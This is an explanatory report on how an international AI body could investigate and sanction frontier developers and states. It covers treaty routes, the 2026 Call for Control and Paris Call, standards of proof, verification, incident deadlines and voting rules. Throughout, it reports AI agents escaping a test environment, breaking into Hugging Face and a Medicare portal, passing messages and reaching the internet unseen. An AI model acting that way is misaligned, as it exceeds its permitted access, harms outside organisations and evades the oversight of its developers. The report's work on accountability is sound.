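# How an international body could hold AI developers and its own members to account

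## Whom an international body can reach, and what exists today

An international body is an organisation that states create, usually by treaty, to do something they cannot do separately. One example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. Governments have begun to discuss a comparable body for artificial intelligence (AI), and any such body will need provisions for dealing with those who break its rules. The provisions have to settle who establishes the facts, who votes, and what the offender loses, which may be its reputation, money, customers or seat. By early December 2026, no international body held such powers over the companies that build the most advanced AI. Drafters therefore have to work from proposals and the record of bodies in other fields.

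A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and as a rule it places no duties directly on private companies. A small number of companies develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and most of the leading companies are headquartered in the United States or China. A treaty with 150 parties could still fail to reach nearly all of these companies if those two governments did not join.

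Harm can also begin before a company sells anything. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Two other American companies, Anthropic and Meta, disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Rules that covered only products on the market would not have applied to these cases.

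### The parties that answer to the body

In this report, a *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its *home state* is the state whose law and courts have direct authority over it, usually because it is headquartered there. *Accountability* is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and attach consequences. A *breach* is conduct that has been found, under the procedure in the rules, to violate a written duty. A *sanction* is a burden or loss of rights that results from a breach.

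Under these definitions, a developer that posts a safety report on its website has been open, but it is accountable only if someone can question the report and act on the answer. Reckless conduct that no written rule forbids is not a breach, and neither is a suspected violation that nobody has yet established. A government that blocks a foreign company's products in a trade dispute is not imposing a sanction, though the company may lose a lot of money, because no finding of a breach came first.

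An international body for AI could hold to account developers, member states, and the officials and outside experts who work for it. A developer might release a model without running a test it had agreed to, or hide a serious incident. A member state might fail to pass a law it had promised, or refuse to let inspectors into the country. An official or expert might sell a developer's secrets, or rule on a case involving a company in which they own shares.

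An international body has very unequal power over its officials, its member states and AI developers. It hires its officials and can dismiss them. It gives member states votes, seats and information, and can withhold these if the treaty allows. It gives developers nothing at the outset, so it has nothing to take away from them. Developers are therefore the hardest to reach, although their conduct carries the most risk. Rules for officials still matter for reaching developers, because a company will resist opening its systems to inspectors if officials can leak what they learn without penalty.

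### Routes to a developer

One way an international body could reach a developer is through a contract in which the developer agrees to admit evaluators, accept set penalties and use a named arbitrator. The body would then need no help from the developer's home state, at least until the developer refused to pay a penalty. But the developer can decline to sign or bargain for weaker terms. The agreement also has to be a contract for this to work, because courts ordinarily can't enforce a signed declaration of intent.

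A second route is through the law of the developer's home state. For pilots' licences, states agree on minimum standards through a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, and write them into their own law. The national authority, which can issue and withdraw licences, deals with the pilot, and the UN agency never does. For AI, the international body would find that a developer had broken a common standard, and the home state would enforce the consequences. This is the only route backed by police, courts and the power to seize equipment, and it covers training and internal use as well as sales. It fails when the home state stays outside the treaty, or joins and then protects a company it regards as a national asset.

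Members can also set conditions on access to their own markets. A toy factory in a country with lax rules must still meet the safety standard of the country where the toys are sold, or customs officers will turn the shipment back. The European Union's AI Act similarly applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and it backs its duties with fines. Members can do this without permission from Washington or Beijing, and their leverage grows with the number of customers in their markets. But such conditions normally apply to the product itself. To reach conduct like the July break-ins, members would have to make sales depend on how the company behaves in its own laboratories, and be ready to go without the product if the company refused.

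The routes can be combined. For instance, a government can refuse to buy from any developer that has not signed the body's terms, which makes the developer's consent less than fully voluntary.

### The Call for Control

The most direct official request for a new body came from Norway and Finland. On 21 September 2026, as the UN General Assembly gathered in New York, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appears on the Finnish presidency's website.

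The signatories ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can obtain scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution", which could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

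Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the statement he signed is less ambitious than that comparison. None of its three requests would let the institution decide that a developer or a state had committed a breach, and the statement includes no sanctions. The leaders address their request for mandatory testing to companies, but a test is mandatory in any useful sense only if someone other than the company can enforce it, and the leaders do not say who would. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the statement has no binding force, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

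Press reports give different numbers of signatories, partly because they count different things. The list on the Finnish president's site has 22 names. Finland accounts for two of them, its president and its prime minister, and one belongs to Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. That leaves 20 countries and the Commission:

- in Europe, Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain;
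- elsewhere, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

The Next Web's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission in the copy the Dutch government published a day later. A late signature or counting Finland twice would explain the difference. The statement stayed open for others to join.

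Which countries are missing from the list matters more than the exact number of signatories. On 22 September, The Next Web found that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not on it. Few leading developers are based in the signatories' territory, so the signatories could regulate little frontier development through home-state law. They have far more influence as customers, because they include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and the Commission. If these governments wanted to act without the United States and China, access to their markets is the obvious leverage they share, though they did not mention it.

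In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take too long to negotiate, leaving companies undisturbed for years. He argued that politicians are losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He wanted the EU and the American government to enforce existing European legislation, laws against computer intrusion, and liability for developers. The irresponsible conduct would soon stop, he said, if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

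Spielkamp has a point about time, since existing laws are already in force. But half of his remedy depends on the American government, which has shown little wish to apply it. Laws against hacking also tend to require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when a program broke in during a test and no employee told it to. His proposal is compatible with a new international body, since a body that works through home-state law would need the same kind of national prosecutors.

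### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later France, which had not signed the Norwegian-Finnish statement, produced its own text. President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants, many by video, and on 9 November the Élysée published the result, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). This time companies signed alongside governments, so the Paris Call relies on consent, though only in its weakest form.

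Sources disagree on how many governments signed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the Canadian prime minister's office named only six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that leaders of eight other states joined Macron, and those eight plus France are the nine on the Dutch list. The Dutch ministry may have counted attendees as signatories, which is a likely reason for the difference. The six governments on both lists certainly signed, but the other three signatures need confirming.

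Both company lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI and four civil-society organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, BetaKit reported. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussion. The European Union had no official representative there, although it sets common rules for its member states, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

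A breach requires a written duty, so the exact wording matters. The verbs in the Dutch government's copy vary greatly in strength.

The developers make the firmest promises. They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to mechanisms that can shut down the models within their control, "including during training and internal use". An outsider could check both in principle, and the shutdown promise covers the laboratory setting in which the July incidents took place. The developers are more guarded about outside testing, and will support evaluation by qualified independent experts only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could cite either phrase to justify turning an evaluator away. The developers promise little on two other matters. They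 "acknowledge" the danger when someone removes a model's safeguards, and they "recognize" the importance of sound internal governance, although they also say they are committed to working on a clear structure with independent oversight.

Governments and companies agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. On incident reporting, they only recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

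Governments promise less by themselves. They commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, who should be able to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. But they only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. ABC Color's summary of the French communiqué overstates this as a commitment to clarify responsibilities.

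One clause comes close to a system of accountability. In it, the signatories commit to ensure strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. The authority with the most direct reach over OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft is American, and the American government has not signed. The clause also leaves open what happens to a developer whose government sets no such standard. The signatories affirm "the principle of responsibility and accountability for all actors", but they create no body to which a developer would have to explain its actions.

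The text also contains no sanctions regime. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's communiqué included neither sanctions nor a timetable. BetaKit observed that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported a complaint from the French AI safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth. The article also pointed out that there are no shared risk limits, which are levels of danger at which every signatory has agreed to stop. Without them, two companies can both keep their commitments and still reach opposite decisions about the same hazard.

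Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the contents of the AI safety declaration. But he told Global News, for *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, that it "will never work" without enforcement and regulators to follow up, because this sort of thing "hasn't worked before".

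That is an assertion from an interview, though recent history lends it some support. The Paris signatories cite the voluntary Frontier Safety Commitments, which leading developers made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all made those commitments well before their models broke into other organisations. The commitments therefore did not prevent the kind of event that alarmed governments in 2026. This does not prove voluntary promises worthless, because nobody can tell how many more incidents there would have been without them. The better case for the Paris Call is that companies have put their names to written duties, and a later body could attach consequences to the more precise ones.

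### The American objection and the bodies that already exist

The United States objects to UN authority over AI even in mild forms. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which gathers existing research into an annual report. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members, for terms starting in February 2026, the American delegate insisted on a recorded vote. She called the Panel and a related discussion forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She argued that the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2,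 with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

President Donald Trump repeated the objection at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," while promising to watch the technology closely.

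The American complaint overstates the Panel's power, since the Panel summarises research and regulates nobody. But it deserves to be taken seriously as a forecast of how Washington would receive a body with real powers. The votes of 117 governments were enough to appoint the Panel over American opposition, but no majority in the Assembly can oblige the United States to enforce a standard against a company in California.

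Still, the United States does not object to all cooperation. Bessent joined the Paris discussion, and senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, as The Straits Times reported. The American delegate also said that international peace and security is among the UN's proper tasks, and the Security Council discussed AI under that heading on 23 September. Drafters would probably have a better chance of securing American participation if they justified their proposal on security grounds and left enforcement to national authorities.

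Many governments would rather extend existing institutions than create new ones, and the Norwegian-Finnish statement itself gives existing mechanisms priority over any new institution. Besides the Scientific Panel, there is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which the American delegate also objected. It held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), every government has an equal seat there, and developing countries take part with full standing. Their inclusion has wide support. In the debate on the Panel, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for comprehensive international frameworks with fair inclusion.

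Outside the UN, the Paris signatories want to rely on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which national AI safety institutes compare their methods. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker an agreement during his country's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, its AI minister pointed to domestic legislation.

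Building on these forums avoids the years that a founding treaty takes, and the UN ones have near-universal membership. But governments' priorities may delay work on discipline. The Dialogue's organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the first session, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop their own skills and infrastructure. Most other groups put safety first. A body in which every state has an equal say may therefore spend its early years on access to AI, which is a legitimate concern, and turn to discipline late. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed at Paris that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Such differences would complicate a common standard even among close partners.

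The larger obstacle is that none of these bodies has the job of deciding whether a particular developer or government has broken a rule. The Panel assesses evidence, the Dialogue holds discussions, and the network of institutes works on measurement.

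## Establishing that a breach has occurred

Most of the work of establishing a breach would come before any vote. The international body's written rules must state the duty and what kind of event opens an inquiry. Investigators then need access to evidence to make a finding of fact, and the accused developer or state needs a chance to reply before the finding becomes final. Every step needs a deadline, because a party that expects to lose would otherwise gain by stalling.

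The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention sets a detailed timetable of this kind. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and must give them access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival. It receives a draft report for comment within 20 days of the end of the inspection, and the final version is due within 30 days. Yet no government requested such an inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, probably because a request publicly accuses another state. An AI body should therefore allow inquiries to begin in other ways too, such as through a developer's own incident report, a whistleblower's complaint or a decision by the body's investigators.

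In an emergency, officials are most tempted to skip hearing the accused party's reply. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, after a report that someone had got around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. The episode raised questions about the evidence behind the restriction and how anyone could review it, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A body may have to act before it hears the developer, but it should still have to disclose its evidence and set a hearing date.

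### Duties that can be checked and duties that need judgement

The wording of a duty largely determines how hard it is to prove a breach. If developers must report serious incidents within 48 hours, an investigator needs to know when the developer learned of the incident and when the report arrived. If developers must admit evaluators, the investigator needs to know whether they did. Whether a developer exceeded a limit on training computation also has a yes-or-no answer in principle, because the computation used to train a model can be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform.

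Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals for such limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Most are thresholds at which oversight would begin, though one proposal would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Any fixed threshold also becomes less meaningful over time, since better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Some researchers want to revise the threshold every couple of months, far faster than governments can amend a treaty, so drafters would have to put the number in an annex that the body can change by itself.

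A precise rule can also miss the danger. A developer could stay under every one of these limits and still lose control of its agents during a test. A duty to maintain "adequate safeguards" would cover that case and others that nobody foresaw, but two competent panels could disagree about whether the same laboratory's safeguards were adequate. Tests of the model would not settle the disagreement. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in the wording of a test can alter the result, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot at present certify a system as safe. When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Some researchers expect regulators to show that a model is dangerous, while others want the developer to show that it is safe.

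One way to narrow the disagreement is to make each developer write down its specific safeguards, have experts approve them, and then check whether the developer followed them. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted, after the Hugging Face attack, that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. If the rule required only adequate monitoring, lawyers could argue for months about what that admission proves. If OpenAI had filed a plan containing those measures, the admission would have established a breach. Experts still have to use judgement when they approve a plan, but they do so before any harm occurs and without a particular culprit in mind.

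### Keeping investigators apart from voters

Most bodies do not let the people who vote on a breach collect the evidence for it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, developed its current arrangement during the war in Syria. From 2014 its Fact-Finding Mission established whether someone had used chemical weapons there, but had no authority to say who. A separate mechanism, which the OPCW ran jointly with the UN, named those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The following year the OPCW's member states voted to give the task of identifying those responsible to the organisation's own staff, who set up the Investigation and Identification Team.

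In its first report, in April 2020, the team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team stressed that it was not a court and could not make a final finding that Syria had violated the Convention. It gave its conclusions to the member states, which had to decide how to respond.

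Separating the investigation from the vote has practical advantages. Governments have allies and trading partners to consider, so if their delegates gathered the evidence, the accused could dismiss it as political. Investigators who also voted would have a motive to defend their first suspicion. Separation also lets a government accept the facts and still oppose a particular sanction. It did not persuade the accused in this case, since Syria refused to cooperate with the team and both Syria and Russia rejected its findings. It is more useful for persuading undecided governments.

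Staffing investigations would be harder for an AI body, because few people can reconstruct what happened inside a frontier laboratory, and many of them have worked for a developer or may want to. The body would need fixed terms for its investigators and a rule that takes them off cases involving former or prospective employers.

### How strong the evidence must be

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a fairly low standard of proof, suited to a team that hands its conclusions to others. Civil courts in common-law countries usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Sports doping tribunals require "comfortable satisfaction", which falls between that civil standard and the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

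Drafters can choose between these standards of proof by comparing the harm done by the two possible mistakes. Suppose that, given the evidence, the probability of a breach is *p*, that a false finding of breach would do harm *F*, and that missing a real breach would do harm *M*. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* if the body finds a breach and *p* × *M* if it does not. The body should therefore find a breach when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a false finding is four times as harmful as a missed breach, the threshold is 80 per cent.

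One standard of proof therefore cannot suit every consequence. A demand for more documents does little harm to an innocent developer, so modest evidence can justify it, but exclusion from a market could ruin one and so needs stronger evidence. If a missed breach might lead to a catastrophe, *M* is very large and pushes the threshold towards zero, and the body could then punish a company on little more than a rumour. It would be better to set a low standard for brief protective measures and a high one for lasting sanctions.

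### When a party refuses access

Investigators can prove little without access, so a developer with something to hide benefits from refusing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests two ways to remove that advantage. The rules can presume that a party that refuses to cooperate has committed the violation under investigation, or they can define the refusal as a separate procedural violation. In a precedent from nuclear inspection, the IAEA's governing board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 for failing to cooperate fully on undeclared nuclear material.

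The presumption is the stronger deterrent but can produce false findings. A developer might refuse because its home state forbids it to hand over certain data, or because it fears that an inspector will leak the design of its next model. Making refusal a separate breach avoids this problem, since investigators need to prove only that they asked for something they were entitled to and did not get it. The rules could also let developers offer another way to supply the same information, and apply the presumption only to those that reject every alternative.

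A duty to cooperate has to be specific, however, because developers rarely refuse outright. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, and sued the company on 16 November. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that his complaint describes the company's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information" together with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office, and no court has yet tested the allegations. An international body would have to judge the same kind of dispute if its rule required only "full cooperation", whereas a clerk could check whether the records had arrived if the rule listed which ones a developer must produce and when they are due.

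### What inspectors could verify

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, which gives inspectors something physical to look for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors could begin at once to count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to check that they stay there, if governments let the inspectors in. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology either. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to whoever is responsible.

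It is much harder to establish what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Inspectors could compare the data from any of these with the work the developer declared. But until researchers solve a long list of technical problems, a determined state could probably circumvent all three. A developer might also spread one large training run across many smaller data centres, each of which looks harmless. Both papers assume an opponent with the resources of a government, so a company that faces subpoenas and police at home would find it harder to cheat.

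Inspectors may soon have at least a basic way to confirm that the model they tested is the one the developer uses, but they could not conclude from a good test result that the model is safe. For some years, then, a body's most reliable findings would concern reports, records and access to premises. It would have far less basis for declaring that no secret training run exists.

### The Hugging Face attack

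OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked it whether OpenAI's data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI's technical report and an independent one came out on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

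If a 48-hour rule had applied from when OpenAI traced the attack, the company would have complied with a day to spare. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives two earlier dates that matter more. In late May, an internal team noticed agents passing messages and reaching the internet, neither of which should have been possible. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The leaders who handled it either did not know about the agents' message board or did not grasp its significance, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several signs that the company missed.

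A 48-hour deadline running from 5 July would have brought a report to the body by 7 July, four days before the attack. A 15-day deadline would have let the report arrive as late as 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The shorter deadline would have helped only if the rules covered near misses, since on 5 July OpenAI knew of no harm to outsiders. The rules would also need to specify whose knowledge starts the clock. If it starts only when senior managers understand a problem, a company gains time by keeping them ignorant. If it starts when any team sees something odd, the body will receive many trivial reports. A workable compromise is to require a short notice whenever agents get past a barrier meant to contain them, and a full report only if the incident proves serious.

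By 22 July a body could have found who was responsible, because OpenAI had admitted that it was. By late August it could have described how the agents behaved. But the independent report would not have given it a finding on whether OpenAI's precautions met a required standard, because the investigators' terms of reference did not cover that question.

### The Medicare portal

A month before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent obtained non-public files from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. This happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI notified the Australian government 83 days later, on 10 September.

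OpenAI did not know about the access for most of that period. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament indicate that its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline). OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Canberra. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He apologised and said OpenAI had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported.

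California law gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. In November 2026, an expert panel advising the state's governor recommended cutting the deadline to 48 hours. The table applies both periods to the two cases.

| When the clock starts | Due under a 48-hour rule | Due under a 15-day rule | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: a team notices forbidden activity, late May | Early June at the latest | Mid-June at the latest | No public notice until 21 July |
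| Hugging Face: security incident opened, 5 July | 7 July | 20 July | No public notice until 21 July |
| Hugging Face: attack traced, 20 July | 22 July | 4 August | Public statement, 21 July |
| Medicare: incident recorded, by 12 August | 14 August | 27 August | Email to the government, 10 September |

On these dates, OpenAI notified Australia two weeks after the 15-day limit and almost four weeks after the 48-hour one. That does not mean it broke California law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says that a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds major property damage, and also lists models that deliberately evade their developer's safeguards. Only the evasion category might fit the Medicare case, in which an Australian review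 found that no sensitive personal data had been accessed. The law also requires a report to California's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the victim. A shorter deadline would not have helped Australia without a broader definition of an incident and a duty to notify whoever was affected.

The Australian government also failed to pick up the warning promptly. OpenAI wrote to an address where the public reports security flaws, and nearly 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email. The prime minister's office learned of it after nine days. An international body would need a staffed contact point in every member state, or a 48-hour rule would move the delay from the company to the government.

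An international body might not have found the breach by itself. Kwon agreed that the Australians might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. The evidence was in OpenAI's records from June, but the review that found it covered billions of agent runs. By October the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search for similar cases. No inspectorate could match that effort across several developers, but an international body could require each developer to search continuously and could check samples of the results.

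The two cases were not isolated. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, says developers have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers found them. OpenAI published its own disclosure framework on 16 September. Two days later, an Australian official's summary of press reports said the company had six business days to publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure". OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so it also decides when the six days begin.

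### Evaluators who depend on the developer's goodwill

The independent report on the Hugging Face attack came from two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), praised the company's openness. When they pointed out gaps in the first set of records, OpenAI invited them back and supplied far more.

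OpenAI nevertheless controlled the terms. It set the range of dates and could redact any non-public information, although the investigators could announce whether it had withheld anything important. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions didn't cover whether the company's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, or whether its own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. The investigators couldn't query the model mainly responsible or collect data directly from OpenAI's systems. There was too much material to read by hand, so they used another OpenAI model to analyse it, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack.

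METR took no payment except about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. But its work depends on good relations with developers, and an investigator who relies on developers for future invitations has a reason to be tactful. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. Another METR staff member told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories.

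Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes two remedies proposed by the California panel. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost their independence or lacked the necessary expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting companies choose their own. Assignment seems more valuable, because a licensed auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to please the client. An international body could go further and pay the auditors itself, from a levy on all developers.

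Neither remedy guarantees that the auditor will see enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving evaluators the kind of access employees have, Biometric Update reported. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University would require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and keep dangerous technical findings confidential. These terms are sensible, but a developer that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it as soon as the questions become awkward.

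A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* at the online forum LessWrong suggested that the law should instead compel developers to give investigators access once an incident passed a set level of severity, as it does for the US National Transportation Safety Board after a plane crash. Investigators would not need an invitation, but only the home state could enforce their access, and employees might become more guarded. American law reduces that problem for the Board by keeping its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to fear speaking openly. A body that imposes sanctions could not promise the same protection in all its inquiries. It could run a protected inquiry into what went wrong and have separate investigators gather their own evidence on whether there was a breach.

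## Who votes and how large a majority is needed

After investigators submit their report, someone has to decide whether to accept it and what the offender should lose. In most existing bodies, governments decide by voting. A *voting threshold* is the share of votes a decision needs, together with the rule on whose votes count. Negotiators tend to argue about the share, but changing whose votes count can reverse a result just as easily. The literature on AI gives them little guidance. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, lists the choice between consensus and simple majority as an open question.

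### Full membership or a smaller council

The simplest arrangement is a meeting of all member states in which each has one vote. The UN General Assembly and the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties work this way. Such meetings are slow to convene. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference normally meets once a year, and a state that wants a special session needs the support of a third of the members. The OPCW and the IAEA therefore give urgent business to a smaller council. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members, and the IAEA's board has 35 and can ordinarily meet at 72 hours' notice.

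Both organisations favour states with large industries in the field when filling council seats. Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing board names the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, adds the most advanced state from any region those ten leave out, and lets the full membership elect the rest. The Chemical Weapons Convention normally reserves 16 of its 41 council seats for the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. An AI council filled in this way would always include the United States and China if they joined. It would gain the governments with the most expertise and the most power to enforce a decision, but the home states of the most likely offenders would help decide the cases against them.

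Members can also lose their vote. An OPCW member that owes two full years of contributions has no vote unless the Conference excuses it. The IAEA has a similar rule, and Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote on Iran's case in June 2025 because they had not paid enough, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). This sanction does not need a majority vote, because the treaty bases it on the amount a member owes. An AI treaty could also suspend votes for breaches of other duties that are easy to check. For instance, a state that missed the deadline for passing a promised law could lose its vote until it passed the law.

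### Thresholds in use

The table compares nine rules from existing bodies. "Votes cast" means votes for and against. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) settles trade disputes between governments.

| Body and decision | What it takes to pass | Effect of an abstention | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
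| IAEA board: finding a state in non-compliance | More than half of votes cast | None | Half of those voting |
| UN General Assembly: important questions, such as suspending a member's rights | Two-thirds of votes cast | None | Just over a third of those voting |
| OPCW Conference: matters of substance | Two-thirds of votes cast, after 24 hours spent seeking consensus | None | Just over a third of those voting |
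| OPCW Executive Council: matters of substance | Two-thirds of all 41 members | Same as a no | 14 members |
| European Parliament: censuring the European Commission, which must then resign | Two-thirds of votes cast, and more than half of all members | None in the first test, same as a no in the second | Just over a third of those voting, or half of all members by withholding support |
| EU, Article 7: finding a serious and persistent breach of the EU's values | Unanimity among the other member states, with the Parliament's consent | None among the states | Any member state except the accused, or the Parliament |
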